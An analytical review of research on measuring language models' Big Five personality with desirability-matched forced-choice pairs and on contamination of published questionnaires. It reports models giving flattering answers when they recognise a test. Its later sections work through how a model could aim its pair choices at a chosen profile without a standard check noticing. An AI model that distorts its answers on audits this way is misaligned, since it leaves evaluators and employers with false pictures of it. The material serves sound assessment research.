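The statements come from a public set of 100 Big Five items by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each one would be in an adult, from 1 to 9, with the same instructions that researchers give to human raters. Each model rated the whole set 30 times in random order, and a statement's desirability is the average of its 60 ratings. Collecting such ratings from people takes time, and Hommel (2023) had already proposed machine ratings as an alternative in *Expanding the methodological toolbox*.

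The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. Okada and colleagues also had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95.

The researchers dropped two statements about voting, because voting also depends on politics and eligibility, and used an optimisation program to choose 30 pairs from the remaining 98 statements. The program could use each statement only once and had to pair statements from different traits. Each trait had to appear 12 times and each of the ten combinations of traits three times, the same layout as the Thomas-Kilmann instrument. Between 40% and 60% of the pairs had to be mixed-keyed, with one statement positively keyed and the other reverse-keyed.

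Within these rules, the program first made the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible. It then minimised the sum of the squared differences over all 30 pairs without increasing that largest difference. In the finished inventory, the largest difference is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03. For example, "Make friends easily" and "Get chores done right away" both have a desirability of 8.07, and "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties" both have 1.03. Li, Shi and colleagues had allowed differences of up to two points on a ten-point scale.

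The match is less exact than these figures suggest. Four of the statements have an average of 9.00, so both models gave them the top rating every time. The program therefore treated "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" as equally desirable, although one could get a much higher rating than the other on a longer scale. If the models' ratings of statements differ from people's ratings as much as their ratings of adjectives do, the difference is typically about 0.9 points. That is thirty times the average difference within a pair, so people may not find the paired statements equally desirable.

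### Fifty characters and two instructions

The researchers drew the 50 characters' trait levels at random, with the same correlations between traits as in people. They described each character in five sentences, one per trait. Each sentence expressed the trait level through adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", much as Serapio-García and colleagues had done. They then prompted the model to answer as that character would.

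Each character then answered the same 60 statements in two formats. In the first, the model rated one statement at a time from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the second, it compared pairs of statements on a scale where 1 meant that the left one was much more accurate, 4 meant "about the same", and 7 meant that the right one was much more accurate. Psychologists call this second format graded forced choice, although an answer of 4 avoids the choice.

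The characters completed both formats under two instructions that the psychologist Adrian Furnham had used with people in 1997. One was to present themselves as they really were (honest), and the other was to give a really good impression (fake-good). The nine models produced 81,000 answers in total.

The fake-good condition measures how well a model can play someone trying to make a good impression when instructed to do so. Okada and colleagues treat this instruction as a stress test. Salecha and colleagues found that models shift towards favourable answers even without it, and that shift might respond differently to the desirability-matched format.

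### Scoring the pairs with a Thurstonian model

If researchers simply count how often each trait wins, the scores are ipsative. Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a trait from the probability of each answer. For the ratings, the model is

$$\Pr(Y\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\theta-\kappa_k)}}$$

where $Y$ is the answer from 1 to 7 and $\theta$ is the respondent's trait level, with 0 as the average and 1 as the standard deviation. The discrimination $a$ describes how strongly the statement depends on the trait, and it is negative for a reverse-keyed statement. The threshold $\kappa_k$ describes how hard it is to reach answer $k$. A seven-point scale has six thresholds.

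The pairs require a Thurstonian item response model. As *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) explains, this type of model extends Thurstone's theory of comparative judgement, under which each option has a hidden utility. In the version for these pairs, the utility of a statement is $a\theta$, its discrimination times the respondent's level on its trait. The answer depends on the difference between the utilities of the right and left statements,

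$$\eta=\frac{a_R\theta_R-a_L\theta_L}{\sqrt2},\qquad \Pr(Y\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta-\kappa_k)}}$$

where dividing by $\sqrt2$ keeps the difference on roughly the same scale as a single utility. Each pair has its own six thresholds.

The software then estimates each respondent's traits from the answers. It assumes that every trait follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and it moves a respondent's estimate away from 0 as far as the answers justify. Okada and colleagues fitted one such statistical model per format to the pooled data from all nine language models and both instructions, so scores within a format share a scale. The five estimates no longer have to add up to a fixed total.

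The model assumes that a higher trait level always makes a positively keyed statement more attractive. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) describes an alternative, the unfolding model, in which a statement appeals most to respondents whose trait level matches the level it expresses. The unfolding model could suit moderate statements better, but most of the 60 statements are far from moderate.

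### The faking effect

For each character and trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the fake-good score. The faking effect for a trait is

$$d_z=\frac{\text{average shift over the 50 characters}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifts}}$$

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a shift in the flattering direction.

This statistic depends on both the size and the uniformity of the shift. If the characters' scores rise by an average of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effect is 4. If they rise by an average of a full point with a standard deviation of 1, the effect is only 1. The figures are therefore comparable only with human results that use the same denominator, and many human studies instead divide by how much scores vary between people.

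| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Significant shifts, out of 45 (nine models, five traits) | 45 | 4 |
| Faking effect, averaged over traits | Above 0.5 for most models | Typically 0.5 or less |
| Correlation with the assigned profile, honest answers | Often higher | 0.5 or more for most models |

When the models answered with ratings, the fake-good instruction raised agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness and lowered neuroticism in every model. All 45 shifts were significant at the 1% level after correction for the number of tests. Reaching that level with 50 characters requires an effect size of nearly 0.6, so even the smallest shift was moderately large.

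An effect on the pairs has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so the 41 non-significant shifts could be anywhere from zero to medium size. Okada and colleagues treat only effects up to 0.2 as negligible and acknowledge that some models still faked noticeably. The pairs generally reduced faking most in the models that had shifted most with ratings. Larger models in a family sometimes faked less on the pairs than smaller ones, but not consistently.

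The pairs recovered the assigned profiles somewhat less well. Okada and colleagues call a correlation with the assigned profile strong if it is at least 0.7 and acceptable if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and most models had correlations of at least 0.5. Calling 0.5 acceptable is generous, since a score with that correlation shares only a quarter of its variance with the trait it is supposed to measure.

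They recommend that researchers use ratings to recover a character under honest conditions, and matched pairs when the respondent has a reason to look good, as in a safety audit. This advice depends on why the faking effect fell.

### A rise on every trait at once

Suppose a character has an extraversion of 1 and a conscientiousness of 0. The statement on the left is "Get chores done right away" and the one on the right is "Make friends easily". Both discriminations are 1, and there is a single threshold at 0. The character then starts faking, which raises both traits by 1.

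| | Honest: extraversion 1, conscientiousness 0 | Faking: extraversion 2, conscientiousness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rating "Make friends easily" above the threshold | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Probability of rating "Get chores done right away" above the threshold | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Probability of favouring "Make friends easily" in the pair | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both ratings rise, but the answer to the pair depends on the difference between the traits, which is still 1, so the probability stays at 0.67. The pair therefore does not reveal that the character has inflated its description of itself. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) points out that the probabilities in comparisons of this kind depend only on differences between the options' strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength does not change the probabilities.

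A small faking effect on such pairs could therefore mean either that the format stopped the model from giving flattering answers, or that the model raised all its traits by similar amounts, which the score couldn't show.

Pairing a flattering statement with an unflattering one would reveal the rise. If the left statement were "Shirk my duties", with a discrimination of -1, the difference would be $(1+0)/\sqrt2$ before faking and $(2+1)/\sqrt2$ after. The probability of favouring "Make friends easily" would rise from 0.67 to 0.89. But "Make friends easily" has a desirability of 8.07 and "Shirk my duties" has one of 1.03, so anyone who wanted to make a good impression would know which to choose.

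*Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the central dilemma of forced-choice design. Accurate scores require mixed-keyed pairs, but resistance to faking usually requires pairs keyed in the same direction. Pairs keyed in the same direction provide little information about the sum of the two traits, and none if the two statements depend equally strongly on their traits. The paper cites a simulation in which making 20% of the blocks mixed-keyed was enough for reliable scores, provided that the statements were good indicators of their traits.

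### The keying of the thirty pairs

Twelve of the inventory's 30 pairs are mixed-keyed, the minimum that the program allowed, but they are weaker evidence that it passes this test than they first appear. All 12 contain a neuroticism statement, and neuroticism is the one trait on which a low score is flattering. For example, "Respect others" is positively keyed for agreeableness and "Remain calm under pressure" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism, so the pair counts as mixed-keyed although both statements are flattering.

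Scoring neuroticism as emotional stability reduces the number of mixed-keyed pairs from 12 to 0 without changing the statements. In 16 pairs, both statements are then keyed to the flattering end of their traits, and in the other 14, both are keyed to the unflattering end.

So the 12 pairs can detect agreeableness and neuroticism rising together, but a character that is faking raises one and lowers the other. If a character moves all five traits by an amount $\delta$ in the flattering direction, the comparison in a flattering pair changes by

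$$\Delta\eta=\frac{(|a_R|-|a_L|)\,\delta}{\sqrt2}$$

and in an unflattering pair by the same amount with the opposite sign. With discriminations of 1.2 and 0.8, a rise of 1 changes the comparison by 0.28, while the corresponding ratings would change by 1.2 and 0.8 on the same scale. With equal discriminations the change is zero. The inventory can therefore detect a uniform rise only through differences in how strongly the statements depend on their traits.

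The scoring adds to the problem because it keeps the estimate near the starting assumption of 0 when the answers contain little information about a respondent's overall level. This would happen under both instructions, so the two estimates would differ little however much the character had faked.

The chosen statements made this almost unavoidable for the program. Statements keyed to the flattering end have desirabilities of at least 6.45, and those keyed to the unflattering end have desirabilities of at most 4.98. Pairing one of each would create a difference of at least 1.47 points, eight times the largest difference in the finished inventory.

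### Faking that cancels out in the average

Real faking is unlikely to raise every trait by the same amount, because a character that already scores high on a trait has less room to improve. The faking effect can miss this kind of distortion too. Suppose one character has an agreeableness of 1 and a conscientiousness of -1, and another has the reverse. When told to fake, both present themselves as 2 on both traits. Suppose also that the pairs measure only the difference between the traits, so each score is the distance from the character's own average.

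| Agreeableness score | Character 1: honest, faking | Character 2: honest, faking | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 2 | -1, 2 | +2 |
| Matched pairs | 1, 0 | -1, 0 | 0 |

On the pairs, one character's score falls by 1 and the other's rises by 1, so the faking effect is zero. But faking has erased both profiles, so nobody could distinguish the two characters by their answers. A model could produce this result by choosing "about the same" for every pair.

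Li, Zhang and colleagues guard against this in their own experiment by measuring both the average shift and whether respondents keep the same rank order when they fake. For the nine models, the equivalent of the rank-order measure would be the correlation with the assigned profile under the fake-good instruction. Okada and colleagues define this correlation for both instructions, but they compare the two formats only under the honest instruction. A model whose pair scores still correlated with the assigned profiles at 0.6 while it was faking would be much stronger evidence of resistance than a small average shift.

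### What the recovery correlations can show

Okada and colleagues recognise that a format could reduce faking just by flattening all the scores, and they use the recovery correlations to rule this out. The correlations show that the pairs retain a lot of information about the characters, but not whether the pairs can detect a uniform rise.

Suppose the pairs measured the differences between a character's traits perfectly but contained no information at all about the character's average level. With neuroticism reversed, let $u_t$ be the character's level on trait $t$ and $\bar u$ its average over the five traits. The score would be $u_t-\bar u$. If the traits have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, the correlation between this score and the true level is

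$$\mathrm{Corr}(u_t-\bar u,\;u_t)=\sqrt{\left(1-\tfrac15\right)(1-\bar r)}$$

The correlations the researchers used to generate their characters average 0.314, for which the formula gives 0.74. The formula is exact only if all the traits correlate equally, but the actual correlations also give 0.74 for each of the five traits. A test that could not detect a uniform rise could therefore still reach the range that Okada and colleagues call strong. A correlation well above 0.74 would show that the pairs contain some information about the average level of a model's characters, but one between 0.5 and 0.74 would not.

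The existing data could show whether the pairs can detect a general rise in scores. The 50 characters differ in their assigned average level, with a standard deviation of about 0.67, so a researcher could correlate that average with the average of the five estimated scores under the honest instruction. A high correlation would mean that the pairs can detect such a rise, and the small faking effects would then be good evidence that the models had stopped inflating their answers. A correlation near zero would mean that the small effects were largely built into the test. Okada and colleagues have made their data and code public, so this analysis would take little work.

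Measuring more traits can reduce the problem. If the traits are uncorrelated, the same formula gives 0.89 for 5 traits and 0.98 for 30, because the average level makes up a smaller part of each score. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that simulations and one practical application support this solution, but they consider it too demanding for most purposes.

### Whether the loss matters

A score that a respondent can't raise by giving flattering answers is useful even if it doesn't measure the overall level of the traits. For example, a company may want to know whether its tutor character comes across as more conscientious than sociable, which depends on the difference between the two traits. Matched pairs are probably a safer way to find out than ratings, provided that faking doesn't distort the profile.

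Comparing models with one another is harder. The single factor behind four traits in the study of 244 models may indicate that training has moved some models further towards desirable answers than others. If so, the models differ mainly in their average level, which these pairs measure worst. Two models with the same profile could get almost identical scores even if one really is kinder, calmer and more careful than the other.

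Whether that is a fault depends on where the common factor comes from. A test should remove the factor if it reflects only flattering self-description, but if it reflects how the models behave, removing it discards the main difference between them. Questionnaire answers can't show which explanation is correct, whatever the format.

### Other limits of the comparison

Okada and colleagues point out that the comparison of recovery puts the pairs at a disadvantage, because 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 choices. If the ratings recovered a profile with a correlation of 0.90 and random noise were their only source of error, halving their number would lower the correlation to about 0.83. So part of the loss may come from the smaller number of answers instead of the format. A fair comparison would use 60 pairs against the 60 ratings, or 30 ratings against the 30 pairs.

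GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated the statements and took the test, so the researchers matched the pairs by these two models' own standards. The three Claude models had no influence on the matching. The two raters agreed closely, so the other seven models' ratings are unlikely to differ much from theirs, but it would be easy to have those models rate the statements too. It is also a little unfortunate that the study uses the two raters as its examples when it plots full profiles.

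Kilmann and Thomas's check, which compares the difference in desirability within each pair with respondents' choices, would also work here. It matters especially for pairs at the top of the scale, where separate ratings can't distinguish the statements.

Finally, the models answered as characters throughout. Okada and colleagues argue that a model without a character has no known true profile, so nobody could tell whether a format had removed the flattery or the personality. That's a good reason, but the results don't show how Claude Opus 4.5, for example, would describe itself on the 30 pairs, or whether its default answers are flattering. *The Unsampled Truth* also questions whether a model's answers mainly reflect the assigned persona and the meaning of the item, as such designs assume.

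### Forced choice and faking in people

Psychologists have much more evidence on whether forced choice reduces faking in people, including several meta-analyses. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, compared forced-choice scores between low-stakes and high-stakes situations, both real and simulated. Scores were on average only 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high. But the increase was larger for the aspects of personality most relevant to the job, which suggests that people fake selectively.

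The fake-good instruction asked the nine models only to make a good impression in general. The researchers had matched the statements on that kind of desirability, not on how well they suit a particular job. Nobody appears to have tested the 30 pairs with a job description.

Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, also found that the forced-choice format resists faking. They give two estimates of the average effect in each setting: 0.46 and 0.12 in experiments, and -0.14 and -0.25 in real selection. They suggest that faking is partly a laboratory phenomenon. Telling a model to fake is also an extreme condition, so the results for models may overstate how much they would distort their answers without that instruction.

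Tests differ widely around these averages. For conscientiousness, Martínez and Salgado found an effect of 0.49 with quasi-ipsative inventories, whose totals can vary somewhat, against 1.27 in the comparison they report. An effect of 1.27 would move an average person to the 90th percentile, so forced choice alone does not guarantee a small effect.

The human figures that Okada and colleagues show beside their own come from a meta-analysis by Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023). Stehlík (2024) explains in *Fighting with faking in personality assessments* that the meta-analysis used only studies with matched versions of both formats, which makes the comparison between formats fairer. On ratings, the models' faking effects were about as large as people's. Okada and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences between models and people, because the human studies used many different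 tests and scoring methods and did not always control desirability. Giving people the same 30 pairs would allow the best comparison.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the trade-off in an experiment with people. They built four forced-choice tests from the same statements, varying how strictly the statements were matched on desirability and how many blocks were mixed-keyed. Stricter matching made the tests harder to fake, while tests with more mixed-keyed blocks agreed better with ordinary ratings. All four tests were similarly reliable. The researchers conclude that a compromise can work, with most blocks closely matched and a minority mixed-keyed.

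A similar compromise would be worth trying on language models. Six of the 30 pairs (20%) could be truly mixed-keyed, with a flattering statement set against an unflattering one, while the other 24 stayed closely matched. A model told to fake would probably give the flattering answer on those six, so its faking effect would rise. Researchers could then score the test with and without the six pairs to see how much of the test's resistance to faking depends on leaving them out.

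For people, evidence from outside the questionnaire also supports forced choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which forced-choice scores predicted important work outcomes better than ratings did. This is hard to explain if the format only discards information, and it is the main reason to believe forced choice can remove distortion from people's scores. Okada and colleagues compared the models' scores only with the descriptions in the prompts, so they have no equivalent evidence for the 30 pairs.

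## Memorised items and when they invalidate a score

Okada and colleagues gave their nine models new pairs of statements, but the statements themselves came from a public list. Most other inventories used on language models are also easy to find online. *Open Models, Closed Minds?* (2024), a study of how well open models imitate human personalities, prints all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory in its appendix, numbered and in order. A model trained on a large part of the internet was therefore probably trained on the questionnaire too, perhaps along with its scoring rules. Researchers call this contamination.

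Contamination matters if a model's knowledge of the test changes its answers, which is much harder to show than the knowledge itself. Contamination does not automatically make a score worthless, just as a psychologist who knows an inventory by heart can still answer it truthfully.

### Five probes on 21 models

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attempt to measure this knowledge in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. (The Han who led *The Personality Illusion* is a different researcher.) They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory, a 40-item values questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad. Each model completed each of five tasks, or probes, three times.

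- **Recalling an item.** The model gets the questionnaire's name and an item number, and must reproduce the wording. The score is the similarity in meaning between its answer and the real item, as measured by a separate language model.
- **Filling in a keyword.** The researchers remove the most informative word from an item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and the model must supply it.
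- **Naming the trait.** The model sees an item and a list of the questionnaire's traits, and picks the one that the item measures.
- **Applying the scoring key.** The model gets an item, its trait and the answer options, and must state how many points each option earns.
- **Hitting a target score.** The model gets an item, its trait and a score, such as 1, 3 or 5, and must choose the answer that earns it.

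| Probe | Chance or reference value | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall (similarity) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Keyword (share correct) | 0.16 to 0.41, depending on the questionnaire | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Trait naming (F1 score) | 0.20 with five traits | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Scoring key (average error in points) | 1.60 on a five-point scale, 1.94 on a six-point scale | 0.44 | 0.01 |
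| Target score (average error in points) | 1.73 on a five-point scale, 2.17 on a six-point scale | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Han and colleagues calculated the reference value for item recall by comparing each item with a short definition of its trait. For trait naming, the reference value is $1/N$, the expected score of a model that guesses among $N$ traits. For the points assigned to each option on a $K$-point scale, it is the average error of a model that guesses, $(K^2-1)/(3K)$. A random answer on a five-point scale misses a target of 1 or 5 by 2 points on average and a target of 3 by 1.2 points, so the reference value for the three targets is their average error, 1.73.

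The keyword probe has no true baseline, because no comparable model is known to have been trained without the items. Han and colleagues instead use the 10th percentile of their own 21 models. This is a weak standard, since a group's average nearly always exceeds its own 10th percentile. The comparison shows how much the models differ, but not whether the typical model was trained on the test.

### What the models remembered

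The average item recall of 0.31 is no better than the reference value of 0.32. When a typical model tried to recite an item, its attempt was therefore about as close to the real wording as a dictionary-style definition of the trait. The models scored slightly above the reference on the Big Five Inventory (0.36 against 0.32) and the Short Dark Triad (0.24 against 0.19), and below it on the other two questionnaires.

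GPT-5 did far better on the Big Five Inventory. A second model rated each recalled item's similarity to the original from 1 to 6. GPT-5 averaged 5.74, while 16 of the 21 models averaged below 2. But GPT-5's similarity in the main measure was only 0.67, possibly because one text included the opening words "I see myself as someone who" and the other did not.

Low recall doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to recite 98.5% of the Big Five items, leaving two answers out of 132. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 71.2%, but the answers it gave had an average rating of 4.63. A model may decline because it doesn't know the text or is reluctant to reproduce it. It may also know an item without knowing its number.

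The keyword probe gives stronger evidence of memorisation, at least for GPT-5, which supplied the right word for 84% of the Big Five items. Some items are identical without their keywords. "Is talkative", "is reserved" and "is inventive" all become "I see myself as someone who is", followed by a blank. Three other items are identical after "tends to be", and so are "can be tense" and "can be moody". The prompt gave neither the questionnaire's name nor the item number, so a model could get at most one item right per group on average. The highest expected score is therefore 39 out of 44, or 89%, which is close to GPT-5's result. Some of the other keywords are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but a model seems unlikely to do this well without having learned the list.

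Most models did much worse. On the Big Five Inventory, the average was 34%, and Qwen3-14B scored 21%. The average was higher on the values questionnaire, at 57%, but its items are usually two sentences long, and the second often makes the missing word easy to guess. For instance, if the second sentence mentions wanting a lot of money and expensive things, "rich" is an obvious guess for the first.

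Han and colleagues conclude that the Big Five and values questionnaires are more contaminated than the other two, and suggest that this is because researchers cite them more often. The keyword results only partly support the conclusion, since the Moral Foundations Questionnaire averaged 35%, about the same as the Big Five Inventory.

### Knowing the trait without knowing the test

The near-perfect trait naming is the weakest evidence of memorisation, because anyone who knows what neuroticism means can match it with "worries a lot", even if they have never seen a personality test.

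Newly written items can show how much of this ability comes from comprehension. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the Big Five Inventory and the 40-item values questionnaire combined, to make the trait or value behind each one harder to spot. "Worries a lot" became "lies awake replaying tomorrow's appointments and what could go wrong with each". They then asked eight models whether each item measured a given trait or value. The average F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for the Big Five and from 0.70 to 0.63 for values, so the models could still identify most of the traits in wording they had never seen.

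The scoring and target probes have the same problem. Their prompts name the trait and include a reminder to reverse the score when necessary, so the model only has to work out whether agreeing with the item indicates more or less of the trait. This evidently doesn't require memorising the test. Qwen3-14B had memorised little of the Big Five Inventory, yet it made no scoring errors on it and missed the target scores by only 0.03 points on average.

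A large scoring error is also ambiguous, because a model may be familiar with a questionnaire but apply a consistent scoring rule backwards. Llama 3.1 405B probably did this on the Big Five Inventory. Its average error was 2.25 points, well above the 1.60 expected from guessing and close to the 2.4 that would result from listing every set of scores in reverse order.

Han and colleagues also report that larger models in a family tend to have lower errors and higher F1 scores, and suggest that scale may amplify contamination. But larger models also understand sentences better, which could explain the same trend. The study needed a control set of unseen items. If GPT-5 had hit its targets equally well on newly written items, the result would have shown skill at reading questionnaires rather than contamination.

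### Exposure, ability and use

People often use the word "contamination" without distinguishing three claims: that a model has seen the test, that it can use what it knows about the test when asked, and that it does use this knowledge when it simply answers the questionnaire.

The evidence for exposure is strong for GPT-5 on the Big Five Inventory, reasonable for a few other models, and weak for the average model. The evidence for ability is strong for most of the newer models, although the knowledge may come from comprehension rather than memory. The study has no evidence on use, because every probe told the model what to do. No probe compared a model's ordinary scores with the scores it would have had without exposure, a comparison Han and colleagues leave to future work.

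A model can identify what an item measures and still not answer accordingly. In the data from Song and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B identified the traits behind the original Big Five items almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. But the trait explained only 15% of the variance in its item scores, not significantly more than the 9% expected from random grouping. For Gemma 3 4B, the trait explained 79% of the variance, even though the model was much worse at identifying the traits (F1 score of 0.67).

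The correlation between the two figures is -0.71 across the seven models that have both. Seven models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and a model that rates itself about equally on every trait would also have a low share of explained variance. But if models generally recognised the trait and adjusted their answers to match, the correlation should be positive.

The best evidence that models use their knowledge is still the experiment by Salecha and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when it could tell it was taking a personality test. The experiment concerns recognising a kind of test, which doesn't require remembering particular items.

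### What memorisation puts at risk

If a model uses what it knows about an inventory to answer it, several assumptions behind the score may fail. The most basic is that the answers describe the respondent. Han and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might instead reproduce a profile it has read about, which becomes more plausible as more papers report how agreeable ChatGPT is.

Repeated answers may also stop being independent evidence. If a model has learned that the usual response to an item is "agree", it will repeat that answer across a hundred runs. Test-retest reliability would be high, but it would measure how well the model had learned the response.

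The items on a scale are meant to contribute separate pieces of information, so that errors on individual items cancel out. Suppose that a model recognises the trait and first settles on a level to present, which differs from its usual behaviour by an amount with variance $\sigma_\delta^2$. It then answers each of $k$ items at that level, with independent noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The error variance of the trait score is

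$$\sigma_\delta^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}$$

If both variances are 0.5, the error variance is 1 with a single item, 0.55 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred. Extra items reduce the noise but don't correct the wrong level, because the model applied the same level to every item. Cronbach's alpha would still rise towards 1 as the number of items grew.

Comparisons with human norms are questionable even if the model isn't trying to look good. A percentile shows where a score falls among people, most of whom had presumably never studied the scoring key. If GPT-5 knows and uses the scoring rules, ranking it at the 90th percentile for conscientiousness compares it with people who took the test under different conditions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* warns more generally that several assumptions behind validating tests on people have not been established for models.

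### Aiming for a profile on matched pairs

Matching paired statements for desirability removes one way of distorting a score, but a model that knows which trait each statement measures can still distort it. Okada and colleagues, for example, pair "Make friends easily" with "Get chores done right away", and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties".

Suppose a model answers to appear conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable, open and extraverted, in that order of priority. In the first pair it chooses the statement about chores, because conscientiousness ranks above extraversion. In the second it chooses the statement about getting back at others, because that lowers its agreeableness score instead of its conscientiousness score. Neither choice depends on which statement sounds better.

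Each trait appears in 12 pairs, three with each of the other traits. The model favours conscientiousness over the other trait in 12 pairs, agreeableness in 9, emotional stability in 6, openness in 3 and extraversion in none. It could produce any other order just as easily. It would choose the same statements if we swapped left and right, and it would get the same profile every time.

Kilmann and Thomas's check would not catch it either. The model's choices don't depend on the tiny differences in desirability within the pairs, so the correlation between the two would probably be near zero. A researcher could easily take that as evidence that the answers were honest.

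Matching still limits the model, because it can't favour all five traits in every comparison. But an employer who wants a careful bookkeeper and doesn't mind a shy one would be completely fooled.

A model could do all this without having seen the test, since it only has to understand the statements. Rewording the items would therefore prevent it only if the new wording also made the traits hard to identify.

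### Coaching and retesting in people

People who take a questionnaire twice have also seen the items before, and psychologists don't discard the second score for that reason. But some people may repeat answers they remember, which would increase the agreement between the two scores and make the test look more reliable than it is. Psychologists use alternate forms, which have different items, partly to avoid this problem.

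Coaching is closer to the case of a model that knows the scoring key. In experiments by Robie, Phillips and colleagues, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than working adults unless it was coached on the measures that detect faking, although its training data presumably included material about personality tests. Background knowledge of a test evidently doesn't always improve a model's score, even when the model is faking.

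Neither comparison shows how much exposure to the items changes the score of someone who isn't trying to fake. Researchers could measure this directly in a model by giving it an alternate form with unseen items.

### A test with newly written items

The researcher would write a second set of items for each trait after the model's training cutoff and keep them off the internet. The new items should match the old ones in keying, desirability, length, use of negation and how easy the trait is to recognise. Paraphrases of the old items wouldn't work, because they might trigger the model's memory of the originals.

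Before the comparison, a group of people should answer both sets, to show how much the new items differ from the old ones for reasons other than memorisation. The model should also complete the keyword and trait-naming probes on both sets. If the new items are well made, keyword recovery will be much lower on them than on the old ones, while trait naming will be about the same. This would show that the sets differ in familiarity but not in how obvious the measured trait is.

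The researcher then gives the model both sets under normal instructions, with each item in a fresh conversation. If $M$ is the model's average score and $H$ is the average for people, the effect of familiarity is

$$G=(M_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{new}})-(H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}})$$

Here is an invented example for conscientiousness on a five-point scale.

| | Old items | New items | Difference | $G$ |
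|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 | |
| Model A | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model B | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both models score 4.3 on the published inventory, so they would appear equally conscientious in a study that used only those items. Model A's score drops slightly on the new items, by the same amount as people's scores do. Even if it can recite the whole inventory, its memory of the wording doesn't seem to affect its score. Model B is slightly less conscientious than the average person on the new items. Its published-item score shouldn't be interpreted as a measure of conscientiousness until someone has explained the gap between its two scores.

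The number of items limits how small a gap the researcher can detect. Suppose each set has 20 items for the trait, and the difference between the model's answer and the human average varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of $G$ is then $0.8\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.25. Model B's gap of 0.8 is more than three times as large, so the researcher's choice of items is unlikely to explain it. That choice could easily explain a gap of 0.3. Detecting a gap that small at two standard errors would take about 57 items per set, because running the same items more often wouldn't reduce this error.

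Agreement between the old and new items can rule out a large effect of memorised wording, but it can't show whether the score of 4.2 is accurate. If Model A recognises conscientiousness in every item and presents itself as highly conscientious, it will do so on both sets. Checking the score's accuracy requires evidence from behaviour.

Researchers could get preliminary evidence of whether memorisation affects scores without writing new items. GPT-5 mini recovered the keyword for 57% of the Big Five items, so by this standard roughly 25 items are familiar to it and 19 are not. If its answers were more flattering than people's by a wider margin on the familiar items, that would suggest that memorisation matters. The evidence would not be conclusive, because items with easily guessed keywords may also be ones where the flattering answer is more obvious.

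A more decisive experiment would be to train one copy of an open model on an inventory and its scoring key, train another on unrelated text of the same length, and compare their scores on the inventory. Any difference would show how exposure can change the answers, although in ordinary training such material makes up a smaller share of the text.

### Attempts at new items

No one appears to have run the full comparison, but several studies contain parts of it.

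*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, the scenario test that Popa and colleagues later used to study faking. To build it, Lee, Lim and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad into 1,600 more specific descriptions. GPT-4 then combined each description with five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, which produced 8,000 questions. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a question from someone who walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends makes the walk less peaceful. Two psychologists judged whether the replies in a sample of 200 items expressed a high or low level of the trait, and agreed with the intended level 97.5% of the time.

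The new format reduced two practical problems, refusals and sensitivity to option order. When eight models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the Big Five Inventory's items but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five items. Reversing the options changed 62% of the answers on the inventory and 34% on TRAIT.

However, paraphrasing changed 23% of the answers on the inventory and 25% on TRAIT. If the models had relied on memorised wording, paraphrasing should have changed more answers on the inventory than on TRAIT. This is only weak evidence against such reliance, because the formats differ and the eight models were mostly small and may not have memorised much.

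TRAIT is a poor alternate form for measuring contamination. Models choose between options instead of giving ratings, and give advice instead of describing themselves, so either change could explain a different score. Lee and colleagues compare the quality of the tests but don't compare a model's trait scores on TRAIT with its scores on the older tests.

On TRAIT, models with alignment training scored lower on openness than models without it, at 56 against 68. On the Big Five Inventory, the tuned models in *The Personality Illusion* scored higher on openness than their base versions. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a proper test, but the disagreement is suggestive. One would expect it if the Big Five Inventory's older items elicited flattering answers and TRAIT's newer ones didn't.

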